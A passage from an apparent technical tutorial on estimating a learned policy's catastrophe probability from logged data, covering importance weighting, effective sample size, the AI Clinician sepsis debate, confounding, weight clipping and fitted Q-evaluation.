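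The running example's log has about 50 catastrophes, which gives an error of 14% in the estimated catastrophe rate. If the evaluator trains the policy on 80% of the log and evaluates it on the other 20%, the evaluation data has about 10 catastrophes and the error rises to 32%. If it has none, the formula doesn't work, and the evaluator can only put an upper bound on the rate.

These figures apply to the logging policy's rate. For the learned policy, how the catastrophes came about also matters. In about 40 of the 50 recorded catastrophes, the fatal choice was the only risky choice in the episode. Under the learned policy, more than half of catastrophes would come after at least one earlier risky choice, and the log contains only about 10 such episodes.

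### Effective sample size

The standard measure of how much of a log remains useful after weighting is Kish's formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish. For episodes with weights w₁, …, wₙ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The formula for n_eff comes from comparing two averages. If every outcome has variance σ², whatever its weight, the weighted average Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². A plain average of m outcomes has variance σ²/m, and the two variances are equal when m is n_eff. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n, and if one weight is far larger than the rest combined, n_eff is close to 1.

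Importance weights average 1 under the logging policy, so in a large enough log n_eff is about n / E_b[w²]. In the running example, a risky choice multiplies the weight by 4 and a cautious one by 0.842. The average squared factor for one decision is

0.05 × 4² + 0.95 × 0.842² = 1.474.

Over ten decisions this becomes 1.474¹⁰, or about 48. Catastrophes end a few episodes early, which lowers the figure to 46.5. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000 / 46.5, or about 215.

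With 50 decisions per episode, the average squared weight is about 200 million, and the effective sample size is 0.00005. The log would need about 200 million episodes to be as informative as one episode run by the learned policy.

An evaluator who applies Kish's formula to the recorded weights will usually get too high an effective sample size. The formula can never give less than 1, and it would typically give about 20 for a log of 10,000 of these 50-decision episodes. The result is too high because the episodes with the largest weights are missing from the log. About half of the learned policy's episodes would contain ten or more risky choices, but the log would contain only one or two such episodes. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with ten-decision episodes. The log is slightly more likely than not to contain no episode with five or more risky choices, in which case the formula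 gives about 700 instead of 215. A high effective sample size is therefore only weak reassurance, although a low one is a reliable warning.

The effective sample size can be small even when each episode is a single decision. Karampatziakis and colleagues give an example with 20 possible answers. The logging system chose its preferred answer 90% of the time and otherwise picked one of the 20 at random, so each of the other answers had a 0.5% chance of being chosen. A new policy that agreed with the old one half the time and otherwise chose at random would have an effective sample size of 1% of the log, because each matching answer in the other half has a weight of 200.

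The evaluator can also apply Kish's formula to the catastrophic episodes alone. In the running example, the 50 recorded catastrophes are equivalent to about five equally weighted ones, so the estimated catastrophe probability has a relative error of about 1/√5, or 44%. This limit applies to methods that reweight whole episodes. If the evaluator could assume that every risky decision carries the same risk, all 50 catastrophes would count equally and the error would return to 14%, but the estimate would depend on that assumption.

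### The AI Clinician

A well-known treatment policy for sepsis shows what can happen when a log is weak on several of these checks. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a policy for dosing intravenous fluids and vasopressors, trained on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. Every four hours, the program assigned the patient to one of 750 states and recommended one of 25 dose combinations. The return was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

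They trained 500 versions of the policy, kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, gave a median value of 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. They concluded that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments was "on average reliably higher", but also called for clinical trials.

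The AI Clinician recommends a single action in each state, so one disagreement with the doctors would normally reduce a patient's weight to zero. Komorowski and colleagues avoided this by evaluating a softened policy that took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This gave every patient some weight, but often so little that it didn't add much evidence. If a patient received a treatment that doctors chose half the time in that state, and the AI Clinician recommended a different one, that disagreement would multiply the patient's weight by about 0.0008.

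A few months before that paper appeared, Gottesman and colleagues had tested a similarly learned policy on records from the same Boston database. They randomly split 19,275 patients into training and test groups 50 times. Of the 3,855 patients in each test group, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments the learned policy recommended, so the rest had zero weight. These patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

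Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but Kish's formula would give an equal or smaller number. About 21% of all patients died, so a group of 25 would include about five deaths, and probably fewer if the patients with short stays were healthier.

The estimates depended heavily on the estimator. The two unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A model of how patients respond to treatment estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. Because later rewards counted for less, even a policy that saved every patient would score only about 50 unless it also shortened their stays. A weighted doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' treatment decisions. A weighted estimator that didn't use the model showed no clear advantage for the learned policy, and it scored a policy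 of never treating anyone highest. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those who had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same pattern in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains how this can happen. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critical patients, so the evaluation of a policy that does gives almost no weight to the patients most likely to die.

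Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 patients. In the case they showed, it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. They used sicker patients and one-hour steps, so the case is evidence about the approach, not the original policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the system had shown how reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations.

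Later work has mostly strengthened the doubts about evaluation. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records from the same database, varying the policy, reward, patient group and performance measure. With a reward based on a standard early-warning score, the doctors' actual average return was −4.39, where higher is better. Some estimates for other policies follow.

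| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Learned policy (deep Q-network) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Learned policy (implicit Q-learning) | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Both estimators ranked random dosing above the doctors. The doubly robust estimator also ranked giving everyone maximum doses above one of the learned policies. Luo and colleagues recommend including such obviously poor policies in every evaluation. This takes little effort, and if an estimator ranks one of them above the doctors, the evaluator has good reason to distrust its other results.

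Moving the policy to a different setting raises further problems. The 2025 survey *Beyond Prediction* lists an attempt to apply the AI Clinician to emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour and 49% had received no treatment.

### Confounding

Komorowski and colleagues' second piece of evidence was that patients were least likely to die when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die. All three policies usually recommended much smaller doses than the largest ones doctors gave, so the patients whose doses were furthest from the recommendation were mostly the sickest.

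This is an example of confounding, in which something influences both the action and the outcome. If the log records how ill each patient was, the evaluator can compare patients who were equally ill. If it doesn't, the evaluator can misjudge the learned policy even with a perfect estimate of what happened in the log.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference with two averages. Let u be the unrecorded influence and Y the outcome:

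in the log: E[Y | s, a] = Σᵤ E[Y | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

if the policy imposes the action: E[Y | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[Y | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

The log's average outcome for action a is taken over the values of u that were present when the logging policy chose a. The learned policy doesn't have u as an input, so it will take a regardless of u's value. Its average outcome for a can therefore differ from the log's whenever the logging policy's choice depended on u.

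*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives an example with two actions and a hidden condition that is present half the time. Suppose the condition is ice on the road, which a human driver can see but the car's sensors don't record. Action 1 is always safe on a dry road but safe only 10% of the time on ice. Action 0 is safe 90% of the time on a dry road and always safe on ice. The driver takes each action half the time on dry roads and never takes action 1 on ice.

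| | Safe in the log | Safe if a policy always takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 96.7% | 95% |
| Action 1 | 100% | 55% |

Every recorded use of action 1 was on a dry road, so it appears perfectly safe in the log. A policy with no information about ice would also use it on icy roads, and the policy's true safety is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Ranking the actions by their logged outcomes also puts them in the wrong order.

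Most of the earlier checks would miss this. The driver takes action 1 in a quarter of all cases, so coverage looks good. For a policy that always takes action 1, the effective sample size is a quarter of the log, far larger than in the running example. The log also contains accidents, but all of them follow action 0. If the sensors had recorded ice, the coverage check would have shown that the driver never took action 1 on it.

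Confounding can also make a good action look bad. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe doctors who give aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. The patients who get it do worse than others, even if the treatment helps.

No statistical test can show that a log includes every important influence on the decisions. The evaluator has to ask the people who made the decisions what they looked at, then check whether the log contains it. Confounding from unrecorded influences is much less of a concern when software made the decisions using only recorded inputs. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that policies that closely imitate doctors can score well even when the habits they copy have no therapeutic purpose.

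### When a check fails

An evaluator who can't answer the original question from the log may still be able to answer a narrower one, with fewer decisions, fewer possible actions or a less rare outcome. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) tested the first two on sepsis records. It checked whether patients who received different treatments had similar recorded characteristics after adjustment. Reducing the number of possible actions improved this balance. Considering fewer decisions sometimes improved it and never made it worse.

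Another option is to restrict the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only decisions with enough data and policies fairly similar to the doctors'. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, similarly suggest limiting the policy to actions that the records support. This helps but isn't always enough. The AI Clinician could recommend only treatments that doctors had given reasonably often, but small differences from the doctors' choices at each step still add up over a long stay. Karampatziakis and colleagues instead penalised a new policy during training for departing from the old one. This increased the effective sample size up to fivefold, with little effect on average reward.

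In the running example, the evaluator could estimate the risk over only the first three decisions, or limit the learned policy to choosing the risky action 10% of the time instead of 20%.

| | Effective sample size | Effective number of catastrophes | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 215 | 5 | 44% |
| First three decisions only | 3,100 | 10 | 32% |
| Risky action limited to 10% | 6,000 | 39 | 16% |

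Shortening the episode increases the effective sample size about fifteenfold but removes most of the recorded catastrophes, so the estimate improves only modestly. Restricting the policy improves the estimate much more. The restricted policy's catastrophe probability is about 1.0%, half that of the original learned policy, but it may also lose whatever the original gained from taking more risks. The evaluator should report the result as an estimate for the restricted policy, since it doesn't establish that the original is safe.

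An evaluator should not give an estimate when the learned policy depends on an action that nobody has tried in the relevant states, or when the people who made the decisions relied on something important that the log leaves out. The evaluator can still report which check failed and what data would be needed. On the icy road, a million more trips with the same driver and sensors would make action 1 look even more reliably safe, but adding a sensor that detected ice would show that the driver had never tried action 1 on ice.

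## Reweighting logged trajectories

When a log passes these checks, the most direct way to estimate the learned policy's catastrophe probability is to add up the importance weights of the episodes that ended in catastrophe and divide by the number of episodes in the log. This doesn't require a model of the patient, the road or the software. The main difficulty is that a few episodes can account for most of the total weight, and the log may not contain them.

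### Three estimators

As before, Yᵢ is 1 if episode i ended in catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the episode's weight. The *ordinary* importance sampling estimator is

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all the logs the logging policy might have produced is the true probability. This follows from the identity E_b[wY] = E_π[Y] and is true for a log of any size, if coverage holds and the evaluator knows the logging policy's probabilities. In the running example, the average estimate is 1.98%.

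An episode's weight includes a ratio for every decision, even decisions made after the event of interest. Precup and colleagues introduced a *per-decision* estimator that leaves out the later ratios. If Yᵢₜ is 1 when the catastrophe in episode i happens at decision t, and wᵢ,₁:ₜ is the product of the first t ratios, the estimator is

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢ,₁:ₜ Yᵢₜ

This estimator is also unbiased. Given any history, the next ratio averages to 1 under the logging policy, because Σₐ b(a | s) · π(a | s) / b(a | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) = 1. Leaving out the later ratios therefore doesn't change the estimator's average, and it usually reduces noise.

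In the running example, a catastrophe ends the episode, so there are no later ratios and the ordinary and per-decision estimators are identical. But an AI agent might delete a database at its third decision and keep working. If every episode in the running example continued to the tenth decision, even after a catastrophe, the standard error would be 1.60 percentage points for the ordinary estimator and 0.88 for the per-decision estimator.

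Per-decision weighting can do worse than the ordinary estimator when an episode's rewards and penalties nearly cancel. In *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, Bossens and Thomas tested a task in which every step before the last carried a penalty of 1 and, under the policy being evaluated, the final reward exceeded the total penalty by only 1. In the largest version, the per-decision estimator's mean squared error was 50 times the ordinary estimator's, probably because the rewards and penalties no longer cancelled once they had different weights.

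The *self-normalised* estimator, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

p̂ = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This estimator is biased. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is Y, so its average is the logging policy's catastrophe rate. But the estimator is *consistent*, meaning it approaches the true value as the log grows. Its estimate of a probability always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the other two estimators can give values above 1.

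Self-normalising usually reduces the variance greatly, but it hardly helps when catastrophes are rare. In the running example, it lowers the standard error only from 0.88 to 0.87 points. Nearly every episode has Y = 0 and adds nothing to the ordinary estimate, so errors in the total weight matter little. They matter much more if the evaluator estimates the chance of a *safe* episode and subtracts it from 1. The ordinary estimator then has a standard error of 6.7 points, while the self-normalised one still has 0.87. An evaluator using ordinary weights should therefore estimate the chance of catastrophe directly.

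### How the error grows with episode length

The variance of the ordinary estimator depends on the average squared value of wY. Since Y is 0 or 1, Y² = Y, and

Var(p̂) = (E_b[w²Y] − p²) / n

where p is the learned policy's true catastrophe probability. One of the two factors of w can convert the average over the logging policy's episodes into an average over the learned policy's, so E_b[w²Y] = E_π[wY] = p · w̄. Here w̄ is the average weight of the catastrophic episodes that the learned policy would produce. Substituting gives

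Var(p̂) = p(w̄ − p) / n

If the evaluator could run the learned policy, every weight would be 1 and the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. In the running example, w̄ is about 39, so the standard error is 0.88 points, compared with 0.14 for 10,000 episodes run by the learned policy. The log is about as informative as 250 such episodes.

To see how this changes with the number of decisions H, consider a catastrophe at a particular decision. The fatal choice contributes 0.05 × 0.01 × 4² = 0.008 to the average squared weight. Each earlier decision passed safely, and multiplies the contribution by

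0.05 × 0.99 × 4² + 0.95 × 0.842² = 1.466.

Adding up the possible times of the catastrophe gives

E_b[w²Y] = 0.008 × (1 + 1.466 + … + 1.466ᴴ⁻¹) = 0.008 × (1.466ᴴ − 1) / 0.466

The sum grows exponentially with H, while the catastrophe probability grows at most in proportion to H.

| Decisions per episode | True catastrophe probability | Standard error, reweighted log | Standard error, running the learned policy |
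|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.31 points | 0.10 points |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.88 points | 0.14 points |
| 20 | 3.9% | 6.0 points | 0.19 points |
| 30 | 5.8% | 41 points | 0.23 points |
| 50 | 9.5% | 1,856 points | 0.29 points |

In long episodes, the evaluator needs about 47% more episodes for each extra decision to keep the same standard error. With 20 decisions, the standard error is already larger than the probability being estimated.

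A well-explored log doesn't remove the problem. Jiang and Xie consider a log made by choosing actions at random. If there are two actions and ten decisions per episode, a learned policy that always takes the same action in a given state will match only about one episode in 1,024. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the variance can even be infinite. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that this can happen when both policies draw their actions from normal distributions.

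### Why the estimate is usually too low

An unbiased estimator is right on average, but most individual estimates can still be too low. Suppose the logging policy causes a catastrophe once in 20,000 episodes. The probability that a log of 10,000 episodes contains none is

(1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.61.

In those logs, the estimate and its calculated standard error are both exactly zero, however dangerous the learned policy is, so the result looks certain. The estimator remains unbiased only because the other 39% of logs give estimates that average about 2.5 times the true probability. An estimate of zero is more likely than not when the logging policy's catastrophe rate is below about 0.69/n, or one in 14,400 for this log.

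An algorithm that chooses policies by their estimated risk will favour those with missing evidence. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of outcomes. It describes filling gaps in the evidence with zero as a risk-seeking preference that favours exploratory policies.

The running example's log has about 50 catastrophes, so an estimate of zero is practically impossible, but about 60% of logs still give an estimate below the true 1.98%. About 8% of the learned policy's catastrophes would follow three or more earlier risky choices. Such episodes have weights of about 90 or more, and a log of 10,000 episodes contains only 0.1 of them on average. About nine logs in ten contain none, and their estimates average 1.83%. The rest contain at least one, which typically raises the estimate by more than a percentage point.

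Logs without these episodes also make the estimate look more precise than it is. The standard error calculated from such a log is typically about 0.4 points, less than half the true figure of 0.88.

*Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) explains why the errors are lopsided. Weights and rewards are never negative, so an estimate can't fall below zero, but one heavily weighted episode can push it far above the true value. Such large overestimates are rare, but they are the dangerous error when estimating reward because they can make a bad policy look excellent. If the evaluator is instead estimating the probability of catastrophe, the danger is an estimate that is somewhat too low, which is the common error.

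### Choosing between policies

Evaluators often want to know which of two policies is safer, and these errors may affect the two estimates to different degrees. Doroudi and colleagues call a selection method *fair* if it chooses the better policy at least as often as the worse one. Importance sampling can favor one policy over another even when both are equally similar to the logging policy, as in the chain problem mentioned earlier, where it chose a short-sighted policy about 60% of the time.

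In that problem, each trajectory had 200 steps, and the logging policy moved left or right at random. Moving left earned 1 and returned to the start. Moving right earned nothing until the tenth state, where each further move right earned 10. The short-sighted policy moved left 99% of the time, and the better policy moved right 99% of the time, so their weights had the same distribution. With 1,000 trajectories, Doroudi and colleagues found that self-normalising made the selection much worse, favouring the short-sighted policy about 95% of the time. Normalising probably removed random variation that had sometimes favoured the better policy.

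If the chain ended in a disaster instead of a reward, a policy that heads steadily towards the disaster could look safer than one that has frequent minor accidents near the start.

In their other example, half the episodes had 2 steps and half had 80, regardless of the policy. Policy X usually chose the action that earned 1 per step in short episodes, and policy Y usually chose the action that earned 1 per step in long ones. The logging policy again chose at random.

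| Median estimate | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Running the policy | 1.39 | 39.52 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 1.98 | 0.020 |

Policy Y was far better than X, but both estimators ranked it far lower. Almost every long episode in the log had a weight close to zero, so the estimates reflected only the short ones.

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that longer products of ratios are usually smaller, even though their average is always 1, because ratios below 1 are common in the log and very large ones are rare. In the running example, the typical weight (the geometric mean) is about 0.39 with ten decisions and 0.009 with fifty. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) describes a case where the logging policy is deterministic and the new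 policy departs from it with a small probability ε at each step. Every logged trajectory of T steps then has weight (1 − ε)ᵀ. If ε is 1%, the weight is 0.13 after 200 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000.

Catastrophes often shorten episodes, and long episodes usually get tiny weights. The resulting bias depends on what the evaluator measures. If a policy earns reward for every step it survives, a safe policy earns most of its reward in these long episodes, so a policy that crashes early can appear to earn more. If the evaluator counts catastrophes with self-normalised weights, the long safe episodes are mostly missing from the denominator, which tends to make a policy look too dangerous. In both cases, early catastrophes are better represented than late ones, so a policy that merely delays its catastrophes can look safer than it is.

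Doroudi and colleagues proposed grouping episodes by length, making a self-normalised estimate within each group, and combining the estimates in proportion to each group's share of the log. This solved the problem of the 2-step and 80-step episodes. The method fails when the policy affects episode length. In the running example, every episode with fewer than ten decisions ended in catastrophe, and the log has a smaller share of these episodes than the learned policy would produce, so the grouped estimate would be about 0.65% instead of 1.98%. Doroudi and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the learned policy's mix of lengths. It did much better when length depended on the policy, but still chose the worse policy more often than not in one setting.

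They also give a condition that guarantees fairness, and recommend declining to choose when the log doesn't meet it. For non-negative returns, the condition is

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ ≤ |v₁ − v₂| · √(2n / ln 2)

where w₁ and w₂ are the largest possible weights under the two policies, V₁ and V₂ their largest possible returns, and v₁ and v₂ their true values. Applied to the catastrophe probabilities of the learned and logging policies in the running example, it would require more than 10¹⁵ episodes. Doroudi and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is usually far stricter than necessary.

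### Clipping and smoothing the weights

The usual remedy for extreme weights is to *clip* them, replacing w with the smaller of w and a limit τ. Clipping reduces the variance but also removes part of the estimate. The table below gives figures for the running example, and its last column combines the bias and the standard error into one typical error.

| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
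|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.98% | 0.88 points | 0.88 points |
| 64 | 1.89% | 0.47 points | 0.48 points |
| 16 | 1.71% | 0.33 points | 0.43 points |
| 4 | 1.28% | 0.20 points | 0.73 points |
| 1 | 0.49% | 0.07 points | 1.49 points |

A limit of 16 halves the typical error. A limit of 1 makes the estimate very stable, but the quantity estimated is then almost exactly the logging policy's catastrophe rate rather than the learned policy's. An evaluator who picked the limit with the smallest standard error would therefore pick the worst one in the table.

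Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, derived a limit that rises with the size of the log, so that the bias disappears as data accumulate. When the average squared weight is finite, their rule is

τ = √3 · √(n · E_b[w²] / ln(2/δ))

where δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds a guaranteed bound. With δ = 5%, the limit in the running example is about 615. This introduces almost no bias and reduces the standard error to 0.70 points. The rule is less aggressive than the best limit in the table because it minimises the guaranteed bound instead of the typical error. It also requires the average squared weight, which a log usually makes look smaller than it is.

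The rule's main benefit is protection against very large errors. Metelli, Russo and Restelli proved in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* that, in the worst cases, making an error of a given size ten times less likely takes about ten times as many episodes with unclipped weights. Under the guarantee for clipped weights, reducing that chance from 5% to 0.5% takes only about 60% more episodes.

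Metelli and colleagues proposed a smooth alternative to clipping that replaces each weight w with w / (1 − λ + λw). This pulls every weight towards 1 and keeps it below 1/λ. If λ is 0.002, a weight of 4 hardly changes, a weight of 64 becomes 57, and a weight of 1,024 becomes 336.

Another approach smooths the whole average. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, use

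p̂ = (1/λ) · ln[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(λwᵢYᵢ)], with λ < 0

When a weighted outcome is very large, its exponential is nearly zero, so increasing the outcome further barely changes the estimate. As λ approaches zero, the formula converges to the ordinary estimator. The theory suggests λ = −1/√n when the weighted outcomes have finite variance. In the running example, λ is then −0.01, which gives an average estimate of about 1.82% and a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, similar to the results of clipping at 64.

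Behnamnia and colleagues first tested the formula on numbers with a true average of 1 and occasional extreme values. With 1,000 numbers per sample, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.02 to 0.06, but its estimates were about 16% too low. In a harder test that used importance weights, it had the smallest mean squared error of nine estimators but again underestimated on average.

The estimator was designed partly to ignore abnormally large values caused by noise. In a log that includes catastrophes, a large value may instead be the only record of how the learned policy would cause harm.

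Underestimating rewards is a reasonable precaution because a policy then needs strong evidence to look good. Gabbianelli and colleagues rely on this in their estimator, which adds a small constant γ to the logging probability in each ratio. They note that the resulting bias towards zero is pessimistic because their rewards are never negative. For catastrophes, the same bias is optimistic. If an episode in the running example had only one decision and γ were 0.02, the weight of a risky choice would fall from 4 to 2.9, and the estimated catastrophe rate from 0.20% to 0.14%. Recording each catastrophe as a reward of −1 wouldn't help, because smaller weights would still move the total towards zero.

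An evaluator can make clipping cautious by using clipped weights to estimate the probability of a safe episode, then subtracting that estimate from 1. Any weight lost to clipping then adds to the estimated probability of catastrophe. But nearly all the weight belongs to safe episodes, so the estimate becomes much too high. With a limit of 16, the running example's average estimate would be about 15%, almost eight times the true probability.

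The same bias can affect checks on the log. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* found that when the variance was high, both clipping and self-normalising pushed its check towards showing perfect balance between patient groups. An evaluator who clips should report the estimate at several clipping limits, including no limit. If the estimate keeps rising as the limit rises, much of the estimated danger comes from a few heavily weighted episodes.

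### Leaving out decisions that don't matter

Shortening the product also reduces the variance. Some decisions have no effect on the outcome, so their ratios add only noise. Shen and colleagues call a state *irrelevant* if the expected return from it is the same whichever action the policy takes. In such a state, the learned policy could choose actions as the logging policy does without changing its value, so the evaluator can replace the ratio with 1 and keep the estimate unbiased.

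If risky choices in the running example were dangerous only at the last three decisions, the learned policy's catastrophe probability would be 0.60%. The estimate's standard error would be 0.75 percentage points with all ten ratios and 0.19 percentage points with only the last three.

States in which a catastrophe is already unavoidable are irrelevant too. In a simulated Moon landing, Shen and colleagues' method tended to classify states as irrelevant when the spacecraft had tilted too far to recover. The decisions that mattered came earlier, while the spacecraft could still avoid the crash.

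The irrelevant states are hard to identify from the log. Shen and colleagues compare the weighted returns that followed actions the learned policy favours with those that followed other actions. They treat a state as irrelevant and drop its ratio unless a statistical test finds a difference. This is the wrong default for rare catastrophes. At the running example's tenth decision, the log contains about 500 risky choices and, on average, five catastrophes. At the usual 5% significance level, the test needs at least four catastrophes to detect the danger, so it would miss the danger in about a quarter of logs. If it did so at every decision, the estimate would be the logging policy's catastrophe rate.

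In their grid task with long, harmless detours and 25 trajectories per log, leaving out ratios reduced the standard deviation of the estimates from 6.8 to 2.0 but introduced a large bias. The estimates averaged 1.3, while the policy's true value was about 4.3. Shen and colleagues warn that the method can also distort the estimate when an episode's length is closely related to its return, as it is when catastrophes end episodes early.

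Bossens and Thomas instead build a model of the environment from the log and leave out states where the choice of action changes the predicted value by less than a tolerance ε. On a task where most states moved the agent onwards whatever it did, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.303 to 0.003 in the largest version. The benefit was much smaller on a simulated taxi task, where the error rose slightly in some settings when the weights were self-normalised.

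The tolerance ε needs to be very small when catastrophes are rare. Even if the model is perfect, each omitted decision can add a bias of up to ε. With a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points, ten omitted decisions can add up to 2 points of bias, slightly more than the learned policy's entire catastrophe probability.

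## Estimating with a learned value function or model

Reweighting whole episodes can give two identical catastrophes very different weights. In the running example, every risky choice is equally dangerous. An evaluator who assumes this can weight the catastrophes equally, which makes the estimate much more precise. If the assumption is false, the estimate can be badly wrong, and its standard error will not show this.

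### Plugging in the danger of a choice

The log contains about 5,000 risky choices, and about 50 of them ended in catastrophe, so the measured danger of a risky choice is 1%. The *plug-in* estimate puts this figure into the formula for the learned policy's catastrophe probability:

p̂ = 1 − (1 − 0.20 × 0.01)¹⁰ = 1.98%

The measured danger has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. An error in it changes p̂ by almost twice as much, so p̂ has a standard error of 0.28 points. Reweighting whole episodes gave a standard error of 0.88 points, and would need about ten times as many episodes to reach 0.28. The gap widens with episode length. With 50 decisions per episode, the standard error is 0.57 points for the plug-in estimate and 1,856 points for reweighting.

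In a problem with more states, the evaluator counts how often each next state follows each state and action, then calculates how the learned policy would perform in the resulting model. Jiang and Xie call this "certainty equivalence". The calculation treats the estimated model as exact.

The gain in precision depends on grouping choices that are alike. They would not be alike if, for example, the first risky choice in an episode were fairly safe and later ones more dangerous.

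| | First risky choice | Later risky choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.5% | 3% |
| Share of the logging policy's risky choices | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the learned policy's risky choices | 45% | 55% |

The log would still show about 50 catastrophes in 5,000 risky choices, so the plug-in estimate would be about 2.0%, with a standard error of 0.28 points. The true figure would be 3.7%, and a larger log would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. Importance weighting would still be right on average, because it doesn't assume that the two kinds of choice are alike.

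The evaluator could correct the plug-in estimate by measuring the two dangers separately. The figure for later risky choices would then depend on only about 30 catastrophes, and the standard error would roughly double, to 0.6 points.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Counting doesn't work when almost every state is unique, as when patients are described by hundreds of measurements. *Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) replaces the counts with a regression, which uses similar states to predict how dangerous a new one is.

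Let Qₖ(s, a) be the chance of a catastrophe within the next k decisions if the policy takes action a in state s now and the learned policy makes every later choice. Let cᵢ be 1 if logged decision i caused a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢ′ be the state that followed. Starting from Q₀ = 0, each round calculates a target for every logged decision,

yᵢ = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) · Σₐ π(a | sᵢ′) Qₖ₋₁(sᵢ′, a)

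and then fits Qₖ by regressing these targets on the recorded states and actions. The first round predicts immediate catastrophes. The second adds the danger of one further decision, averaged over what the learned policy would do there, and so on. The running example gives these values:

| Decisions left | Danger after a risky choice | Danger after a cautious choice | Average under the learned policy |
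|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 1.20% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 1.40% | 0.40% | 0.60% |
| 10 | 2.77% | 1.79% | 1.98% |

The calculation doesn't use the logging policy's probabilities, so the evaluator doesn't need to know them. Coverage still matters, but the requirement is weaker than for importance weighting. For a close relative of FQE, Jiang and Xie prove an error bound that depends on how many times more often any state and action occurs under the learned policy than in the log. In the running example that ratio is about 4, whereas the bound for importance weighting involved 4¹⁰, or about a million.

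FQE can nevertheless fail with unlimited data. Jiang and Xie cite a proof that it can diverge even when the regression is exact and the model can represent the true answer. For example, suppose there are two perfectly safe states, and the first always leads to the second, which always leads back to itself. The model has one adjustable number, w, and predicts a danger of w in the first state and 2w in the second, so setting w to zero would be exactly right. But for any current guess w, the target in both states is 2w, and with equal numbers of records from each state, the best-fitting new value of w is 1.2 times the old one. Starting from a guess of 1%, the predicted danger in the first state passes 100% after 26 rounds.

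To rule this out, theorists assume *Bellman completeness*, which means the model can represent both the final answer and the correct targets in every round. Jiang and Xie point out that a more flexible model can violate this condition more than a simpler one. Adding flexibility, the usual remedy for a poor fit, may therefore make the problem worse.

A model can also miss the risk of rare catastrophes and still score almost as well on ordinary measures of fit. In the first round of the running example, a model that predicts no danger anywhere has a mean squared error of 0.000500, and a perfect model has 0.000495. An evaluator who chose between the two by prediction error might not notice the difference.

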